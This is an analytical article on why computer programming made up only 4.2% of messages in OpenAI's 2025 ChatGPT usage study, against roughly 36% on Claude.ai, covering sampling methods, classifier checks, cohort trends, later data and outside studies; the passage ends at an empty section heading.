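# Coding's share of AI use: OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT study and the contrast with Claude

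## What picture of AI use did the study challenge, and how was it done?

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and by July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults used it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, published on 15 September, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) analyzed what those people ask it to do and found that computer programming made up 4.2% of their messages. On the same day Anthropic, a rival company, released figures for its own chatbot, Claude, which showed that coding made up 36% of use on Claude.ai, the service where people chat with it. The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for ‘practical guidance’* compared the two numbers and suggested that people who code with AI may be using something other than ChatGPT. The article called both numbers shares of messages, but Anthropic counts whole conversations, while a message is a single prompt from a user.

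The low figure surprised David Deming, a Harvard labor economist and co-author of the paper, who had expected much more programming. In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a recorded discussion from that week, he said that people talk a lot about AI writing all of an organization's code, but that the data showed only a little of this. His expectation was reasonable, because the best evidence available until then had suggested that programming made up a larger share of AI use.

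### Where the coding picture came from

Before 2025, economists studied AI use mostly through surveys. Deming, Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin ran one in August 2024 and estimated that 39% of working-age American adults had used generative AI. Economists learned from such surveys who used AI and how often, but much less about what people typed into it.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed people's conversations with Claude directly. The researchers all worked at Anthropic, and the paper was the first in the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on what people do with Claude. It drew on over four million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, the first large body of usage data from an AI company. The central analysis, of tasks and occupations, used one million conversations from a single week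 in December. All came from users on the Free and Pro plans, and none from business customers.

The team sorted the conversations using O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to give a language model at once, so the team arranged them in a tree with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the individual tasks at the bottom. A small Claude model first judged whether each conversation might involve an occupational task, and the team dropped those it answered "no" for. For the rest, Claude picked the best match at each level of the tree, down to a single task. The team credited the conversation to the occupation with that task, split the credit if several occupations shared it, and then totaled the occupations by group.

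Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations, followed by arts, design, entertainment, sports and media at 10.3%. Not all of the 37.2% is coding, since the group also includes work such as network administration and data science. Of the two middle branches closest to writing code, software and website development made up about 14% of conversations, and programming and debugging computer systems made up about 11%. Coding in this narrower sense was therefore about a quarter of the total. These users were not necessarily professional programmers, since a hobbyist fixing a script counts the same as a software engineer.

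Two checks support the result as a description of Claude.ai use. Human reviewers read 150 conversations and judged 86% of the labels acceptable at the level of individual tasks and 95.3% at the broadest level. The team also counted user accounts instead of conversations, in case programmers were inflating their share by opening a new conversation for every bug, and the pattern barely changed.

Handa and colleagues warned that their Claude.ai sample quite likely differed in important ways from the data of other AI providers, whose models, features and users are different. But their title refers to tasks performed "with AI", and their abstract reports that "AI usage" concentrates in software development and writing. Someone who read only the title and abstract would take a finding about Claude.ai for one about AI in general. Few could have corrected that impression, because no company with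 a larger user base had published anything comparable.

### Who studied ChatGPT, and on whose data

OpenAI had by far the larger user base. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent 18 billion messages a week. They argue that their data therefore come closer than earlier work to describing the average chatbot user. This argument depends on how many chatbot users are on ChatGPT and has little to do with sample size, because ten million conversations from a specialist product would still describe specialists. Given ChatGPT's large user base, the argument is strong for chatbots. It is weaker for AI use as a whole, because people also use AI models through company plans and tools outside the chat window, which the study doesn't cover.

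All seven authors except Deming worked at OpenAI. Aaron Chatterji was the company's first chief economist and also a professor at Duke University. Zoë Hitzig and Christopher Ong were also affiliated with Harvard, while Tom Cunningham, Carl Shan and Kevin Wadman worked only at OpenAI. The project began in 2024, when Deming presented his survey at the company and Chatterji, who had just joined, decided that OpenAI should do similar research with its own records.

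OpenAI therefore controlled the data, and the economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) remarks on the privileged access this gave the authors. A Harvard ethics board approved the study, and the authors offer their code on request. Outsiders still cannot draw and label a new sample of messages. The same is true of the Anthropic paper, so the comparison relies on each company's account of its own product.

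### From a message to a percentage

The main sample covers messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 on ChatGPT's individual plans (Free, Plus and Pro). According to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, the senders were logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages.

The study's "4.2% of messages" is more like a share of conversations than its name suggests, because of how the team drew the sample. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the team first drew conversations at random, each with the same chance, and then picked one message at random from each. A long conversation therefore counts no more than a short one. Suppose one person exchanges 20 messages with ChatGPT about a piece of code, while nine others send two messages each about recipes. Code accounts for 20 of the 38 messages, or 53%, but a draw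 of one message per conversation will land on code only one time in ten. For OpenAI Signals, the data releases that continue the study in 2026, the company samples messages directly, and it notes that some shares differ as a result.

Before any analysis, an internal OpenAI tool removed names and other identifying details from the messages, and the pipeline unlinked them from users' accounts. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family then labeled each message, and no researcher read any of them.

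As a compromise, the team had the model label one message at a time, but gave it up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. A message can be ambiguous by itself, since "Make it shorter" could refer to a cover letter or a Python function. Whole conversations provide the most context, but many people keep one conversation going indefinitely and use it for unrelated tasks, such as a tax question, a birthday poem and a spreadsheet, so no single label fits.

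Each message went through five classifiers, which are written instructions that tell the model what to decide. One asks whether the message is likely to be part of paid work, and offers "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. The model knows nothing about the sender's job or education, so a "work-related message" in this study is a guess from content alone. Another classifier separates three kinds of intent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines them as follows:

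- Asking means that the user wants information or clarification.
- Doing means that the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task.
- Expressing means that the user shares a view or a feeling and wants neither.

A request for a working script is Doing, but a question about why the script fails can be Asking, so coding falls into both categories. One of the remaining classifiers estimates how satisfied the user was. Another matches the message to O\*NET, as Anthropic did, but uses 332 general work activities instead of the thousands of specific tasks.

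The 4.2% comes from the topic classifier, which the team adapted from one that OpenAI's researchers already used internally. It assigns every message to exactly one of 24 topics. eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) lists the seven broad groups these topics fall into, the last of which is for unclear messages. Three groups contain most of the messages: Practical Guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice; Seeking Information; and Writing. Computer programming is in a smaller group, Technical Help, along with mathematical calculation and data analysis. Because a message can have only one topic, a student's request to explain a Python loop must be counted as either tutoring or programming.

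### How far to trust the labels

The researchers could not check the model against real ChatGPT messages without reading them, so they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another chatbot whose users had agreed to share them for research. People labeled a set of these conversations by hand, and the researchers compared those labels with the model's.

A critique on the Thoughtful Technologist website has the same title as the paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, and argues that this check was weak. The check used only 149 conversations, and the human labelers often disagreed. Their agreement on the kappa scale, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46 for topics and only 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. The critic also wrote a conversation that was entirely about work except for a casual remark at the end, and the work classifier labeled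 it as not work.

That last test is less damaging than it sounds, because the study labels a message drawn at random from each conversation, so a closing "thanks" is included only if it is the message drawn. The small validation set is a more serious problem, and for programming it is worse than the critic suggests. If WildChat had the same mix of topics as ChatGPT, 149 conversations would include about six on programming, far too few to tell how often the model labels them correctly.

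Still, only a very large error would matter for the contrast with Claude. If the model missed half of all programming messages and never labeled anything else as programming, the true share would be 8.4%. For the true share to be 36%, the model would have to miss almost nine in ten programming messages, and code is among the easier things to recognize in a chat. The moderate agreement on topics is a better reason to doubt how well the model separated, say, how-to advice from looking up a fact.

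### Linking use to occupation, and the two sample sizes

To learn what people in different jobs use ChatGPT for, the team had to combine message labels with records of employment and education. It did so in a data clean room, a secure computing environment where researchers can submit queries but cannot see the records. The system ran only queries approved in advance, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. The data section of *How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the authors report no results for groups of fewer than 100 users.

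This part of the study probably explains why published accounts disagree about the study's size. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports 1.5 million conversations. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users, while Sherwood News reports about a million messages and does not limit them to 130,000 users. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. That combination cannot describe the main sample if each conversation supplied only one message.

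The numbers are consistent with two separate samples. The main one has one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, and the topic shares for ChatGPT as a whole, including the 4.2%, come from it. The other has about 1.58 million messages from some 130,000 users, the subset whose occupations the team could study in the clean room. On this reading, the "1.5 million conversations" in OpenAI's announcement are messages from those 130,000 users.

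## What do people use ChatGPT for, and how has coding's share moved?

Chatterji and colleagues found that three topics accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages in their main sample, which covered 14 months: Practical Guidance (28.3%), Writing (28.1%) and Seeking Information (21.3%). Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, compared with 4.5% for translation and 4.2% for computer programming. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%, although some earlier commentary had named companionship as a leading use of AI.

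These figures average over a period when the mix changed quickly. According to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025), Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages between July 2024 and July 2025. Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%, and Practical Guidance stayed near 29%. Deming told the Gazette that Seeking Information is "basically the same thing as Google search", and that much of what the study counts as Writing is work on existing text, such as cutting 1,000 words to 800. Technical Help, which includes programming, fell from about 12% to about 5%.

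Technical Help, which covers programming, mathematical calculation and data analysis, made up only about 5% of messages by mid-2025. Programming alone averaged 4.2% over the whole sample, but its share had probably dropped below that by then. Because the two figures cover different periods, they don't show that nearly all Technical Help is programming.

### Use at work and outside it

Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages. Technical Help made up about 10%, twice Technical Help's share of all messages. Since 27% of all messages were work-related by June 2025, work-related Technical Help came to about 2.7% of all messages, a little over half of all Technical Help messages. The rest came from outside paid work, which includes homework and hobby projects.

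eDiscovery Today adds figures by occupation, which come from the smaller group of users whose jobs the team could study. In computer-related occupations, 57% of messages were about work, the highest share of any group, and Technical Help was common. In non-professional occupations the figure was 40%. People in computing jobs therefore still sent more than four in ten of their messages for other purposes.

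Across all users, non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The briefing reproduces the paper's table of daily volumes, and The Asia Business Daily's *"Make a PPT" to "Recommend a Restaurant"* (2025) reports the same totals:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work messages a day | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4-fold |
| Non-work messages a day | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8-fold |
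| All messages a day | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8-fold |

Work use more than tripled in a year, and its share still fell by 20 percentage points because personal use grew so much faster.

### Did early users change, or did new ones arrive?

One possible reason for the shift is that newer users differ from early ones. In Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, Chatterji says early adopters "were mostly men in tech" and adoption is now broadening. If the first users came for work and later ones came for recipes and homework, the non-work share would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

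Chatterji and colleagues tested whether newcomers caused the whole rise in non-work use by grouping users into cohorts by signup period and tracking the non-work share in each. The share rose in the older cohorts too, and more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within cohorts rather than from newcomers.

So people who joined early also moved toward personal use, but they did not necessarily use ChatGPT less for work, since every cohort sent more messages over time. Someone who goes from 10 work messages and 10 personal ones a week to 15 and 40 has moved from 50% to 73% personal use while sending more of both. A cohort's non-work share can also rise without anyone developing new interests, because some people leave and others may move their work to a company plan, which the study doesn't cover.

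The cohort result also doesn't show that early users coded less. It concerns non-work use, which includes some coding, such as a hobbyist's game, but not a software engineer's bug fix at work. Early users could have kept coding as much as before and started asking about travel and health too, or they could have moved their coding to another tool. Either change would raise the non-work share.

### A falling share of a growing total

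Technical Help's share fell by more than half in a year, but its daily volume still grew. The table below shows each topic's daily volume, calculated by multiplying its share in mid-2024 and mid-2025 by the daily totals for June of those years.

| Topic | Share, mid-2024 | Share, mid-2025 | Messages a day, mid-2024 | Messages a day, mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% | 131 million | 762 million | 5.8-fold |
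| Writing | 36% | 24% | 162 million | 630 million | 3.9-fold |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | 63 million | 630 million | 10-fold |
| Technical Help | 12% | 5% | 54 million | 131 million | 2.4-fold |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 9 million | 184 million | 20-fold |

Technical Help grew from roughly 54 million to 131 million messages a day. Total volume grew 5.8-fold, so the number of these messages would have shrunk only if their share had fallen below about 2%. ChatGPT users were therefore not giving up on technical questions during this period, although it is fair to say that these questions came to matter less to ChatGPT as a product.

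The volumes are rough because the shares come from a sample that weighted every conversation equally, while the daily totals count messages. If technical conversations run longer than others, Technical Help accounted for more messages in both years than the table shows. The growth rate would be off only if technical conversations became longer or shorter relative to the rest. The calculation also covers Technical Help as a whole, so it doesn't show whether programming grew faster or slower than mathematics.

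### The figures up to September 2026

The 2025 paper's series ends in mid-2025. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends it with monthly figures from July 2024 to September 2026. It applies the original classification instructions to one million messages a month from adults on individual plans, which now include a cheaper paid plan called Go.

Rijo (2026) examined the files for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and found that Technical Help fell from 13.5% of messages to 4.6%. Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%, and work-related messages from 51.6% to 32.2%. Practical Guidance rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. Multimedia, which covers making and analyzing images, rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls multimedia the fastest-growing use and dates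 its latest rise to the release of a new image model in April 2026.

The subtitle of Rijo's article reads "coding help fell to 4.6%", but according to the article, that figure also includes mathematics and data analysis, so programming's own share of these messages is lower. OpenAI cautions that the data probably underrepresent technical use because they exclude company plans and Codex, its coding agent.

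Joining the two series into one line would be a mistake, because they were already about five points apart at the start. The work-related share of messages was 47% in the paper for June 2024 and 51.6% in Signals for July. The apparent five-point recovery, from 27% in the paper for June 2025 to 32.2% in Signals for September 2026, could therefore come entirely from the change of sample. Signals draws messages directly, so long conversations count for more than they did in the paper. If people have longer conversations about work than about other things, that alone would raise the work share.

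Technical Help's share still fell within each series, by about seven percentage points in one year in the paper and about nine in a little over two years in Signals. Most of the drop therefore probably happened before the summer of 2025, with a much slower decline since.

The Signals figures also allow a rough check on how much of the decline a changing user base could explain. Users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026, counting only names that OpenAI could classify. Even under the unrealistic assumption that none of these users ever asked for technical help and everyone else asked for it at a constant rate, this shift would have lowered Technical Help's share only from 13.5% to about 11.3%. It actually fell to 4.6%. The share of messages from users aged 18 to 24 also fell, from 39.3% to 30.6%. If they alone had asked for technical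 help, again at a constant rate, its share would have fallen to about 10.5%.

The growth of multimedia explains even less of the fall in Technical Help's share. If image requests had been added on top of all other use, each other topic would have lost about 7% of its share, and Technical Help would still be at 12.6%. The Signals figures can't distinguish between the two main remaining explanations: newcomers may have differed from earlier users in ways that age and gender don't capture, such as whether they write software, or existing users may have devoted a smaller share of their messages to technical matters.

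Technical Help's share in Signals fell by a factor of 2.9, but eDiscovery Today reports that total messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025. Unless total traffic has since dropped by around two fifths, people sent more technical messages in September 2026 than in July 2024.

### Data that OpenAI did not select

All of these figures come from OpenAI's own records. Other researchers have asked users to share their ChatGPT conversations, which avoids relying on the company's choice of data, but the users who agree may not be typical.

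Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 65,689 adults in the United States who opted in to a research panel. A language model classified each conversation under one of 28 main subjects, based on the user's messages. Health and medicine came first with 10.2% of conversations, ahead of work and making images. Coding's share must be below 10.2% if it is its own subject on that list or falls under work, but it could be higher if the list splits coding across several subjects.

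The panel probably underrepresents professional coding to some extent, since people who paste their employer's code into ChatGPT have good reason not to share their history. The Rutgers team also found that the share of conversations about health, including emotional support, rose from 10% to 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for that content instead of relying on a single label. Coding shares based on one label per conversation may be too low for the same reason, though nobody has measured by how much.

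A second outside study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), has the same main title as OpenAI's paper. Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Participants downloaded their complete ChatGPT histories and uploaded them for payment after a script on their own computers had removed names and contact details. The uploads contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

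Personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. Across the four countries, about 21% of conversations were for work and about 20% were for coursework. OpenAI's classifier counts coursework as non-work, so by its definition about four fifths of these conversations were non-work, compared with 73% in the 2025 paper. The difference fits the sample, which includes many students and gig workers and few salaried office workers.

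Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics and got results close to OpenAI's. Practical Guidance was again the largest topic, at 28.8%, followed by Seeking Information (22.0%) and Writing (21.5%). Technical Help made up 8.5%, but that figure covers more than three years, including the early period when technical questions were more common, so it isn't comparable with the 4.6% for September 2026. India had the highest share of programming, at 7.6%. Two thirds of all participants were men, and the Indian and Pakistani groups were especially young and male, which should, if anything, raise the share of programming.

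Coding ranked higher when the researchers looked only at work conversations. They used a clustering program to group similar conversations without preset topics, and coding assistance was the second most common kind. Work made up only about a fifth of all conversations, so even a leading use at work can be a small part of overall use.

The histories also show the same change over time as OpenAI's data. Writing and technical help dominated at first, but practical guidance and information-seeking had overtaken them by 2025. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on how OpenAI samples its messages. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers used OpenAI's topic definitions and applied them with one of its models.

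Because each history belongs to one person, the researchers could also see whether individuals changed, which a signup cohort can't show. They compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points, while requests for information fell by 10.6 points and requests to carry out a task fell by 3.0 points. The rise in self-expression is unreliable because the classifier often mistook ordinary questions for it. The small drop in task requests, which include most programming, gives little evidence that these users stopped asking ChatGPT to produce things for them. A matching figure for programming alone would be stronger evidence.

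Work makes up a larger share of conversations in one outside dataset than in OpenAI's study. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 37,845 Australian conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 and found that most were work-related. The conversations came from WildChat, which gave users free chatbot access in return for their logs. The share is higher partly because Ma and colleagues counted academic, technical and "productivity-oriented" requests as work, whereas OpenAI's classifier looks for paid work. WildChat's mix of users also matters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that these users chose an unusual interface, which skews the collection toward technical people. Even so, the most common detailed topic in the Australian conversations was translation, not programming.

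## Why is coding so much larger a share of Claude's use?

The simplest explanation is that programmers favor Claude. When Anthropic released its first usage figures in February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) added in parentheses that the 37.2% share for computer and mathematical work could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

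1. Anthropic's figure describes conversations on Claude.ai, not chatbot use in general.
2. People who write software use Claude more than other people do, or bring it more of their coding.
3. Coding's share on Claude.ai is therefore higher than its share of all chatbot use.
4. ChatGPT has far more users, so the share across both products must lie closer to ChatGPT's figure than to Claude's.

The last step is mostly arithmetic and would hold even if ChatGPT's users were unusual too. The second step needs evidence and combines two possibilities. Different people may choose different products, or the same person may use different products for different tasks.

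Suppose a developer asks chatbots 20 questions a day, ten about code and ten about other things. If she uses only Claude, coding makes up half of her Claude use, and she doesn't appear in ChatGPT's figures. If she takes her code to Claude and everything else to ChatGPT, coding makes up all of her Claude use and none of her ChatGPT use. In the second case, ChatGPT's figures understate how much its users code with AI.

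### Who uses Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a survey of Claude users, with responses linked to records of their Claude use. About 30% of the roughly 9,700 respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% of respondents were women. On ChatGPT, users with typically feminine names sent about half of all messages in September 2026.

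Anthropic invited a random sample of users, but people chose whether to answer, and the analysis left out anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks. Frequent users may well be more technical than occasional ones, so the 30% could overstate the proportion of Claude users in computing jobs. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gender difference, because if half of Claude's users were women, men would have to be about seven times as likely as women to end up in the sample.

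Usage records support the same conclusion and don't depend on who answers a survey. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude use across American states in November 2025. A 1% larger share of workers in computing occupations was associated with 0.36% more Claude use per person, and this relationship accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation between states. The natural reading is that the computing workers were the ones using Claude, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

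The evidence from other countries is weaker. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. It suggests that usage becomes more varied as adoption spreads. Across all the countries compared, however, the relationship between adoption and the share of computing tasks was not statistically significant.

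Occupation alone probably can't account for Claude's coding share. According to Anthropic's June report, 30% of respondents have computing jobs, which is comparable to computing's share of Claude usage. If those people spent half their sessions on computing tasks and had as many sessions as everyone else, they would supply only 15 of the 30 percentage points. People in other jobs would have to supply the rest by using about a fifth of their sessions for computing tasks. The figure of one half is invented, but it isn't extreme, since 43% of the ChatGPT messages sent by people in computing jobs are unrelated to work. Either computing workers use Claude much more often than others, or many people in other jobs also use it for code.

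Appel and McCrory give three reasons why developer tasks are the most common use of Claude: the model is strong at coding, developers take up new tools quickly and spread them through their networks, and they can usually start without a complex approval process. Only the first distinguishes Claude from ChatGPT. Quick adoption and easy approval should raise coding's share on any chatbot, although word of mouth among developers could magnify the effect of a small advantage in quality.

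### What happened as Claude's user base broadened

If early technical users account for Claude's high coding share, that share should fall as other people join. Anthropic (2026) reported signs of broader use in February 2026. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November 2025, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributed part of the change to an increase in signups that brought more casual users.

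Computer and mathematical tasks still accounted for 35% of conversations. Their share had peaked at 40% in March 2025, then fallen to 36% in August and 34% in November. The influx of casual users barely changed this share, partly because coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. Some of that drop came from students in some countries being on vacation. Personal use grew by as much as coursework shrank, so work stayed at about 46%.

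The 35% may be too high, however. According to the same report, the computing share on Claude.ai had fallen by 18% since August 2025, which would take it from 36% to about 30%. The lower figure also fits better with the drop in the ten most common tasks, since most of the leading tasks involve code. Anthropic says some coding had moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, its coding agent. Whether the coding share held steady or fell moderately, it remained several times ChatGPT's.

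Claude's early adopters also differ less from its newer users than might be expected. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The data include only people who still use Claude, so some of that difference may come from casual users leaving.

### Do people split their tasks between products?

The best evidence that people choose a product to suit the task comes from Anthropic's own products. Cowork is an Anthropic agent for office work, and The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes the company's analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026. About half the use was for business operations and text-based work. Software development made up a small share, because developers tend to use Claude Code for it. The Cowork figures alone would therefore understate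 how much people use Claude for coding.

People also chose between models within the same chat service. Handa and colleagues found that they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for coding and Claude 3 Opus more for creative writing and educational material. But switching models takes less effort than keeping accounts with two companies, so we can't infer from this finding how many people use Claude for code and ChatGPT for everything else. That division of tasks is plausible, but measuring it would require records of the same people's use of both products, and the Anthropic and OpenAI studies each cover only one company's users.

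### Do the two companies count differently?

Differences in method could produce a gap even if people used the two chatbots the same way. Deming raised this possibility when explaining why Anthropic had found a rise in people delegating whole tasks to AI. He said Anthropic classified only messages that could be matched to job tasks, whereas his team studied all messages. Leaving out recipes and small talk would make coding a larger share of what remained.

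Deming's description fits Anthropic's first report, but that report's filter for job relevance was loose, because it asked only whether a conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed the filter were not for work. Most of these still matched a job task. For example, the system matched a conversation about planning one's own meals to the work of a dietitian. To turn a true coding share of 4.2% into 37.2%, the filter would have had to remove almost nine in ten conversations.

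The description fits the later reports less well. For August 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues randomly sampled a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans, excluding those flagged as possible safety violations. The November sample was also random, and 54% of its conversations were personal or for coursework.

The researchers also grouped the November conversations by what users had asked for, which provides a check that doesn't depend on O\*NET's job tasks. One narrow group, for requests to develop, debug and optimize software, contained 147,984 of 999,875 conversations, or 14.8%. That is 3.5 times programming's share on ChatGPT, and it leaves out any software requests that landed in other groups. About 36% of the conversations in this group were not for work. Those non-work conversations alone made up about 5.3% of all Claude.ai use, more than the 4.2% that all programming made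 up on ChatGPT.

The breadth of the categories makes more difference. Anthropic's 36% covers more than coding, while OpenAI's 4.2% covers only programming. The table below shows how the gap changes depending on which categories are compared.

| Comparison | Claude.ai, August 2025 | ChatGPT, 2025 study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer and mathematical tasks against programming | 36% | 4.2% | 8.6 |
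| All computer and mathematical tasks against Technical Help | 36% | 5% | 7 |
| Writing and fixing code against programming | 22% | 4.2% | 5 |
| All computer and mathematical tasks against Technical Help in work messages only | 36% | 10% | 3.6 |

The 22% is the sum of Appel and McCrory's figures for creating code (8.6%) and for debugging and correcting errors (13.3%). It is approximate because their list includes some hardware troubleshooting and omits tasks whose share had barely changed since the first report. But it matches the ChatGPT category better than the full 36% does, and it suggests that the real difference in coding is closer to fivefold than ninefold.

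The last row understates the gap because it compares all Claude.ai conversations, including personal ones, with only the work messages on ChatGPT. A fairer comparison would assume that ChatGPT had the same share of work use as Claude.ai, which was 46% in November 2025. Technical Help made up 10% of ChatGPT's work messages and about 3% of the rest, so under that assumption its share of all messages would rise from 5% to a little over 6%. Claude's greater use for work therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

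Two other differences matter even less. Whether a study counts messages or conversations hardly affects the 2025 figures, because the ChatGPT study gave every conversation equal weight. ChatGPT also makes images, while Claude.ai produced only text when Anthropic began its reports. Without any multimedia requests, programming's share of the ChatGPT data would rise only from 4.2% to about 4.5%.

### Why Anthropic's 2026 report contains two different figures

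Anthropic's June 2026 report seems to give two different figures for coding's share of Claude use. It puts computer and mathematical work at about 30% of usage, but code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, is the main output in only about a sixth of conversations.

One possible reason is that the figures cover different products. The one-sixth figure covers chat and Cowork but not Claude Code. The passage with the 30% figure doesn't name any products, but the survey analysis around it drew on sessions from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. If the 30% includes Claude Code, it should be higher for that reason alone, and it isn't comparable with the earlier figures for Claude.ai.

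The two figures also measure different things. If someone pastes in a broken script and asks why it fails, the task belongs to a computing occupation, but the output is an explanation, which was the most common output at 17% of conversations. The one-sixth figure therefore misses some conversations about code. The 30% figure overcounts coding, because computing occupations involve more than writing code.

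Even the lower figure, one sixth, is about 3.6 times Technical Help's 4.6% share of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, even though Technical Help also counts questions about code. Different definitions can shrink the gap considerably, but none of these comparisons brings it close to zero.

### A third chatbot

With only two companies to compare, either could be the exception. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied a third chatbot, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which was free to use. The main sample was a random selection of about 100,000 American conversations from January to September 2024. A second sample of the same size, used to study how well the chatbot performed, contained only conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

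The researchers used a language model to match each conversation to every relevant activity on the same list of 332 O\*NET work activities that the ChatGPT study used. They matched the user's goal and the chatbot's action separately. If someone wants to fix a printer and the chatbot explains how, the user's goal is a repair and the chatbot's action is teaching. Conversations matched about three user goals on average, and the researchers divided each conversation equally among its goals.

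The most common goals involved learning and communicating, followed by teaching or explaining, and writing. This mix looks much more like ChatGPT's than Claude's. Tomlinson and colleagues contrast their data with Claude's, which they describe as skewed toward coding and mathematics.

Their paper also ranks computer and mathematical occupations among those to which AI is most applicable, but programming could contribute a great deal to that ranking while being a small part of what people do with Copilot. An activity counts toward an occupation's score once it reaches 0.05% of use. Above that threshold, the score depends on how successfully the chatbot handles the activity, how much of it the chatbot can cover and how important it is to the job, not on how much people use the chatbot for it.

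The Copilot study supports the view that Claude is the exception, but it can't confirm ChatGPT's 4.2% because its categories are different. Copilot's users also aren't a neutral sample of AI users, since it was tied to a search engine, which probably attracted people who wanted to look things up. The data are older than most of the ChatGPT sample, and use was already becoming more varied, with the number of user goals needed to cover three quarters of activity rising from 20 to 28 over the nine months. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users probably caused this, since another analysis of Copilot found that individuals narrowed their range of tasks over time.

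### What the gap implies for chatbots as a whole

The coding share across both products depends on how many conversations each one has. Suppose, with invented weights, that ChatGPT accounts for 95% of all conversations on the two services and Claude for 5%. Using the 2025 figures, the combined coding share is:

(0.95 × 4.2%) + (0.05 × 36%) = 5.8%

Claude's much higher share adds only 1.6 percentage points to ChatGPT's figure. For coding to reach 20% of the combined total, Claude would have to account for about half of all conversations. The calculation also treats everything in Anthropic's 36% as coding, which raises the combined share. With the narrower 22%, it would be 5.1%.

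These totals count a quick question and a long programming session equally, and they include only conversations in the two companies' chat services. A developer who moves from Claude.ai to a coding agent therefore lowers the measured coding share, even if the agent writes far more code than the chatbot did.

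## How much coding do the ChatGPT figures miss?

The ChatGPT figures can miss coding in the same way when programmers use a code editor or a coding agent instead. Programmers' choice of tools may therefore lower coding's share on ChatGPT, even though it raises that share on Claude.ai.

OpenAI called coding on ChatGPT a niche activity when it published the 2025 study. Eight months later, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) said that Codex, its coding agent, is "likely shifting technical work toward coding agents". This is an informed guess, since the update gives no figures for Codex.

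Codex can explain very little of the original 4.2%, however. OpenAI first released it in April 2025, less than three months before the study's 14-month sample ended, and it initially ran only from a command line. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), through August 2025 even the average OpenAI employee used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Most of the fall in Technical Help's share had probably happened by then. If people were already moving their coding out of ChatGPT, they were mostly moving it to tools other than Codex.

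The ChatGPT figures probably miss some coding, but people in the technology industry had not abandoned chatbots. Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey*, published in July 2025, found that 83% of respondents used chat interfaces, 33% used AI in code editors and 13% sent requests through an API, which lets other software call a model. Many clearly used more than one. The survey counts people rather than tasks, so someone who does nearly all their coding in an editor and occasionally asks a chatbot for help appears in both groups.

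### What the samples leave out

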